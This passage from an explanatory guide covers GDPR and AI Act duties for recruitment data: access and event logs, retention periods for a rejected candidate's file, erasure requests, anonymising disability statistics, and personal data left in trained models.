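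The candidate has a stronger case for getting a name if the list includes a sales manager with no role in her application. Because he was not following instructions, the Court's main reason for withholding names does not apply to him. She may also need his name to sue him or to show how her colleagues found out. The insurer should still weigh his interests, and might first tell her only his role. If that does not let her pursue her claim, the insurer will probably have to give his name. The Finnish nurse would have had a good argument for getting names on this basis, but only if the hospital had recorded them.

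### The AI Act's event logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a different kind of log, in which high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor its product after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep any logs they control, normally for at least six months. The amended text set out by Osborne Clarke places the same duty on providers in Article 19, and Article 21(2) requires providers to give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. A vendor that hosts the ranking tool may control all the event logs, so the retailer should make sure the contract gives it access to them.

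| | Access log | Event log |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who opened or changed this person's data? | What did the AI system do, and did it work properly? |
| Typical entry | Employee 0417 read applicant 2291's adjustment request | Model 4.2 ranked 400 applications for vacancy 88 and could not read three |
| Main users | Employer's reviewers, candidates, data protection authority | Provider, deployer, market surveillance authority |
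| Legal source | Articles 5 and 32 GDPR | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) AI Act |
| When it applies | Now | From 2 December 2027, for systems subject to the high-risk rules |

The access log and the AI system's event log record different events. If a recruiter opens a neighbour's application out of curiosity, the event log stays empty because the AI system did nothing. The access log would not reveal that an update had made the model give lower scores to people who stammer, since it would show only that the model read the usual fields. The AI Act does not require an event log for an interview scheduler outside the high-risk rules, but the employer should still log who reads the requests in it. The retailer can run both logs on the same software, but it should give them separate permissions, because an engineer investigating unreadable files does not need to know who asked for an adjustment.

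### How an event log becomes a second store of health data

A strange score is easiest to investigate if everything the model received has been saved, so a tool built on a language model may log the whole prompt, including the CV and cover letter, along with the answer. If the retailer's tool scores each of 4,000 applications three times, the log will contain 12,000 copies of applications. These may include the sentence about leukaemia treatment that a candidate put in her cover letter. The vendor's engineers can search the log even if they have no permission to open her application, and the sentence stays in the log after the employer deletes the letter.

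Article 12 does not require this. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. For recruitment tools it asks for events relevant to the three purposes, which the provider can usually record without the text:

- the application's number and version
- the version of the model
- the time, the score and any error code
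- whether a recruiter changed the result

The log can also store a fingerprint of the application, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An investigator with permission to open the original can then confirm that it is what the model read. A fingerprint offers little protection for a field such as "disabled: yes", because someone can compute the fingerprints of both possible answers and see which one matches.

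A vendor cannot use an application to reproduce a fault after the employer deletes it, but the vendor can usually investigate before then or recreate the fault with an invented CV. If it needs the original text, it can copy that one application to a restricted store with an early deletion date, provided the employer has a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition for any health data in it.

Logs can still contain health information after the input is removed. An error message may quote a sentence that the program could not read, and an output such as "absence risk: high" can itself be health data. To test for such leaks, the retailer can submit an invented application that mentions a made-up illness, such as "Varnholt syndrome", then search every log for that name and ask the vendor to do the same, including in its backups and in the logs of any language model supplier.

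## A rejected candidate's file: how long data, logs and models may be kept

Suppose the insurer in Cologne rejects the deaf candidate after her interview. Its email reaches her on 6 September 2028. By then, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to its new ranking tool. The insurer holds her CV, the interviewers' notes, her request for an interpreter, her result in an online test and a ranking score of 71 out of 100. The access log records who opened her file, and the event log records when the tool scored it. She also answered a question about disability for a bias test, and the vendor has used her CV to train its next model.

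### The period follows the purpose

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR ties the retention period to the purpose but does not set a number of months. The employer has to work out when each purpose ends. When candidates apply, the employer also has to tell them the retention period or how it will be determined.

After the interview on 22 August, the insurer needed the interpreter request only to pay the interpreter. German accounting law requires the insurer to keep the invoice for eight years or more. The invoice should therefore give the hours and the vacancy number but not the candidate's name, because a named invoice would still record her disability after all other records of it had been deleted.

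The insurer needed the rejected candidate's CV to fill the post. Once the successful applicant has signed, the insurer has at most two reasons to keep that CV, because the rejected candidate might sue or because it might want to offer her another job. Each reason justifies a different retention period. In 2025, European data protection authorities found an organisation that applied its longest retention period to all its data, which is simple to administer but breaches the storage limitation principle.

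### Six months, derived from German law

Under section 15(4) of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a rejected applicant has two months from receiving the rejection to make a written claim for compensation for discrimination. She then has three months from that claim to sue, under section 61b of the Labour Courts Act. A collective agreement can change the two-month period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
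| 6 September 2028 | The candidate receives the rejection |
| 6 November 2028 | Last day to claim in writing |
| 6 February 2029 | Last day to sue, if she claimed on the last possible day |
| 6 March 2029 | The insurer deletes the file, unless there is a dispute |

The two periods add up to five months. Many German employers keep the file for six, because a lawsuit filed on the last day is in time even if the court delivers it somewhat later.

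For most files, however, six months is longer than these rules require. If the candidate has made no claim by 6 November, she can normally no longer sue for compensation, so the insurer doesn't need to keep her file for the three months allowed for suing. It only has to wait a few more weeks in case she filed a lawsuit without writing to the insurer first, so keeping the file for about three months in total would be enough.

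The best argument for six months is that some candidates discover discrimination late. In *Bulicke* (Case C-246/09, 2010), the Court of Justice accepted the two-month limit on the understanding that it starts only once the applicant knows of the discrimination. A candidate may learn only from an access request in January that the ranking tool deducted points for a career gap. This supports keeping her CV and score for six months, but it is a much weaker reason to keep an interpreter request that long, because a candidate who didn't get an interpreter knows that at the interview. The insurer can therefore justify keeping most of the file for six months and the interpreter request for three.

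Claims for compensation under the GDPR expire much later, but that is a weak reason for an employer to keep everything for several years. The same reason would apply to all personal data, and the employer would hardly ever delete anything. To defend itself against such a claim, it mostly needs records of how it handled the data, such as the date of deletion, and seldom the data themselves.

The insurer should record how it calculated the six months, because the statute may change. In 2023, Germany's anti-discrimination commissioner proposed extending the two months to twelve. The same calculation would then give 16 months.

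### Five years in France, four weeks in the Netherlands

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, publishes a table of retention periods for staff and applicant data, *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026). A rejected candidate's file may stay in the live system until the employer decides on her application. It then moves to a separate archive for five years from the date the post was filled, as evidence in case of a discrimination claim. The CNIL labels these five years mandatory, but the Labour Code article it cites sets a time limit for suing and does not itself require employers to keep files. The article counts the five years from the day the discrimination comes to light, which may be after the post was filled.

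Privacy-Web's *Solliciteren en privacy* gives the usual retention period in the Netherlands as four weeks after the application procedure ends, including for the recruiter's notes, and attributes this norm to the Dutch data protection authority. The recruitment code of the Dutch HR association NVP (2020) also sets four weeks, but counts from the rejection.

The French period is about 65 times as long as the Dutch one. The time limit for suing doesn't explain the difference, because a victim in the Netherlands generally has five years to claim damages after learning of the damage and who caused it. The Dutch norm is based on the end of the selection, whereas under the French one, keeping evidence is a purpose in its own right. A Dutch employer that keeps a small evidence file beyond the Dutch period therefore has to justify doing so.

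A shorter retention period limits the damage from a breach. Privacy-Web reports that hackers reached the data of some 1,500 customers of the recruitment platform Homerun. Companies including the chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely had stored applicants' data there for years. But early deletion can hurt a candidate who needs the file to prove discrimination. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can ask the employer to keep data she needs for a legal claim, even if the employer no longer needs it.

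France and the Netherlands also differ on talent pools, the lists of rejected candidates whom an employer may approach about later vacancies. The CNIL recommends keeping this data for at most two years after the last contact, and only for candidates whose profile interests the employer. These candidates must have consented, or at least not objected. An automatic newsletter should not count as contact, because each one would restart the two years. In the Netherlands, the employer needs the candidate's permission and may keep the data for a year. The NVP code then requires the employer to ask for permission again and update the data.

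In both countries, an employer still needs explicit consent to keep disability data in a talent pool and should delete the data no later than the rest of the profile.

### Why disability data may go into the archive but not stay in the live system

After the interview, the insurer can no longer rely on the employment-law condition to keep the interpreter request, because it has met its duty to make adjustments. To keep the request as evidence, it needs the legal-claims condition in Article 9(2)(f) of the GDPR. Its lawful basis would be its legitimate interest in defending itself.

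This interest is strong in Germany. If the candidate proves facts that suggest discrimination, section 22 of the General Equal Treatment Act requires the employer to prove there was none. An insurer that has deleted the request and its own reply would struggle to show that it booked an interpreter.

The condition can plausibly cover a short period and the few documents that would matter in court, even though nobody has made a claim yet. Under the EDPB's 2018 guidelines on sending data outside the EU, the mere possibility of future proceedings does not satisfy a similarly worded exception. However, storing a request under restricted access for three months is much less intrusive than sending it to a country with weaker protection. The CNIL also accepts possible discrimination claims as a reason to archive application files, although its table does not specifically address health data. If the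 candidate attached a medical certificate that the insurer never needed, the insurer should delete it at once.

None of this justifies leaving the request in the live system, where the next recruiter might find it when the candidate applies for another job. A scheduled retraining of the ranking model might also pick it up. The CNIL says that only specially authorised people may consult the archive, and only occasionally and for a stated reason. The employer can move the files to a separate database or block access to them through permissions. Hiding a file from the default view by marking it "rejected" is not enough if a recruiter can bring it back by unticking a filter.

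The insurer could limit access to the archive to two members of its legal department, keeping out recruiters, vendor staff and AI assistants. The archive should delete each file automatically on a date set when the file arrives. If the candidate makes a claim, the legal department can postpone the deletion until the dispute is over.

### When the candidate asks for erasure

The insurer must erase data that are no longer necessary, even if nobody asks it to. If the candidate answers the rejection on 20 September with "Please delete everything you have about me", the insurer must reply within a month, which it can extend by two more months if the request is complex.

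Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure on any of six grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary, that she has withdrawn her consent, or that the insurer processed them unlawfully. Two of the five exceptions apply here, and they let the insurer keep data that it needs for legal claims or that a law requires it to keep. It must therefore delete her talent-pool profile, her test recording and the copies in its interviewers' calendars and emails, but it may keep the evidence file until its normal deletion date. It has to tell her what it is keeping and why, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court. It also has to tell the vendor and the interpreting agency to delete their copies, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

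An erasure request sent to a recruiter counts as much as one sent to the privacy department. In July 2020, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the Dutch recruitment company Ambitious People Group €6,000 for failing to act in time on three such requests. The company had five brands, each with its own database. One man asked to be removed in October 2018 and named a sister brand in his request. The company confirmed the deletion two days later but had deleted his data from only one database, and the sister brand contacted him twice in 2019. The company deleted all three people's data in September 2019, then told its recruiters to forward such requests to a central inbox.

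The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) suggests that such failures are common. During 2025, 32 authorities contacted 7,943 organisations in many sectors and received 764 answers. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Job applicants and employees were among the groups less likely to ask for erasure. Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years, and many had therefore never tested their procedures.

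More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions, which some organisations applied without looking at the individual case. One organisation believed that the right did not cover personal data in emails. Others closed a person's account but kept the data.

Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be inadvisable, because a backup is meant to restore the system intact. In that case, the employer should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again whenever it restores a backup. Destroying the key is enough to erase the encrypted interpreter request.

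### The AI Act's periods

The AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some records, whereas the GDPR requires deletion as soon as possible. The two rarely conflict if the employer and the vendor store the records separately.

**Event logs.** Event logs must be kept for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The ranking tool scored the candidate on 1 August 2028, so if the six months run from the log entry, they end on 1 February 2029. The insurer may therefore refuse to delete the entry in September 2028, because it is legally required to keep it.

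The six months also end five days before the last day she could sue. If the insurer wants to use the entry as evidence, it should copy that single line into the evidence file instead of keeping the log of all applicants longer.

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. The documentation describes where the training data came from and how the system performed in tests, and doesn't need to include any real person's application. A vendor that includes a real application as an example of a difficult case would be storing it for up to ten years, so it should use an invented one.

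**Bias-testing data.** Condition (e) of Article 4a, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deletion as soon as the bias has been corrected, which can conflict with keeping evidence for a legal claim. If the insurer corrects a bias in October 2028, it must then delete the candidate's answer about her disability, although she can still claim until November and her lawyer might want the test data. The insurer could argue that the legal-claims condition lets it keep the answer, but that would turn testing data into litigation data, which condition (e) seems designed to prevent. The safer course is to delete the individual answers and keep a report of the method and the totals. If she has already made a claim, the question is harder, and no court has settled it.

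### Why totals about disabled applicants may not be anonymous

The insurer can keep the totals indefinitely if they are anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, set three criteria:

- No record isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
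- No linkage: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific about a person that doesn't simply follow from general knowledge.

Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to examine whether someone could realistically identify a person from them.

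Even without a name, a row that reads "deaf, claims handler, Cologne, August 2028" probably describes only one person, so it fails the first criterion.

Even aggregate figures can fail the third. Suppose three applicants for the claims jobs say that they are disabled, and the insurer reports that their average test score was 58. The candidate then has her data erased, and a corrected report gives an average of 61 for the remaining two. Anyone who has both reports and knows that she asked for erasure can work out that her score was 52, because the three scores added up to 174 and the remaining two add up to 122.

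A minimum group size of ten doesn't solve this, because the same subtraction works with groups of twelve and eleven. It also doesn't help when everyone in the group has the same result. If the report states that none of the twelve disabled applicants was hired, anyone who knows who they are learns the result of each. The EDPB gives a similar example: a manager learns that nobody in her team scored the company's culture above 3, so she knows that every member is critical.

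The insurer can reduce the risk by combining figures from several offices and years, rounding them, and not publishing corrected versions of the same report. These steps make the report less useful for finding bias, particularly against small groups such as screen-reader users. The insurer could keep a detailed version for a limited time, treating it as personal data and restricting access, and keep only the broad totals after that.

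Anonymising a copy does not satisfy storage limitation if the original remains. The EDPB draft makes this point, and some organisations in the 2025 erasure action had masked only part of the data and treated that as deletion.

### What remains in a trained model

Deleting the candidate's CV from the vendor's training data does not change a model already trained on it. Whether the model contains her data depends on the kind of model and how the vendor trained it.

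The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, but the opinion did not accept this as a general rule.

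A regression like the Austrian job-seeker model, with a few dozen coefficients fitted to hundreds of thousands of cases, would normally pass this test. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand cover letters might not, because it could reproduce a rare sentence about leukaemia treatment word for word. The vendor can check for this by adding invented sentences to the training data and trying to make the model repeat them. If the vendor trains a model only on applicants who asked for adjustments, anyone who finds out that an applicant's data were in the training set also learns that she asked for one.

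The 2026 draft also suggests comparing results with and without one person's record. If a model trained without the candidate's CV makes the same prediction about her, the prediction comes from general patterns and not from her data. For example, a model that marks down every two-year gap in employment will mark down hers whether or not it was trained on her CV. That may be discrimination, but it doesn't show that the model contains her CV.

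Opinion 28/2024 also considers what happens if the training was unlawful, for example because the vendor had no lawful basis for using the CVs.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the same company uses it | Depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | The user must make an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful |
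| The model is truly anonymous | The unlawful training does not by itself make later use unlawful |

A vendor that trains a model unlawfully and then anonymises it could benefit under the last row, but the training remains a breach. An authority can fine the vendor and order the deletion of the training data or even of the model. The GDPR still applies to every new CV that the model scores. The opinion expressly does not cover special-category data, so it does not settle what happens if the vendor had a lawful basis but no Article 9 condition for the health details.

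The insurer should ask the vendor which job applications it used to train each version of the model. If the model contains the candidate's data, the vendor may have to retrain it without them. A filter that blocks her name in the output does not delete her data from the model.

### The candidate's data, item by item

The periods below assume that she makes no claim. If she does, the insurer may keep the relevant evidence until the dispute ends.

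| Item | Purpose after the refusal | Legal source | Period | Trigger for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV and interview notes | Evidence | Storage limitation (GDPR), German time limits for claims | Six months in the archive | 6 March 2029 |
| Adjustment request | Evidence that the insurer made the adjustment | Article 9(2)(f) GDPR, German time limits | Three months in the archive | 6 December 2028 |
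| Test result and ranking score | Evidence of how the insurer chose | As for the CV | Six months in the archive | 6 March 2029 |
| Talent-pool profile, if she agreed | Later vacancies | Consent, which must be explicit for disability data | One year, then ask again | End of the year, or earlier withdrawal |
| Access log | Detecting and proving misuse | Articles 5 and 32 GDPR | Six months to a year, as the CNIL recommends | Age of the entry |
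| Event log | Monitoring the tool | Articles 19 and 26(6) AI Act | At least six months | Age of the entry, from 1 February 2029 |
| Bias-testing answer | Finding and correcting bias | Article 4a AI Act | A short period set in advance | Correction of the bias or end of the period, whichever comes first |
| Vendor's technical documentation | Proof of compliance | Article 18 AI Act | Ten years from market launch | End of the ten years, but it should contain none of her data |
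| Trace in a trained model | Operating the model | GDPR, if anyone can realistically extract her data | Only while the vendor has a lawful basis and any Article 9 condition it needs | Loss of either, a valid erasure request or an authority's order |
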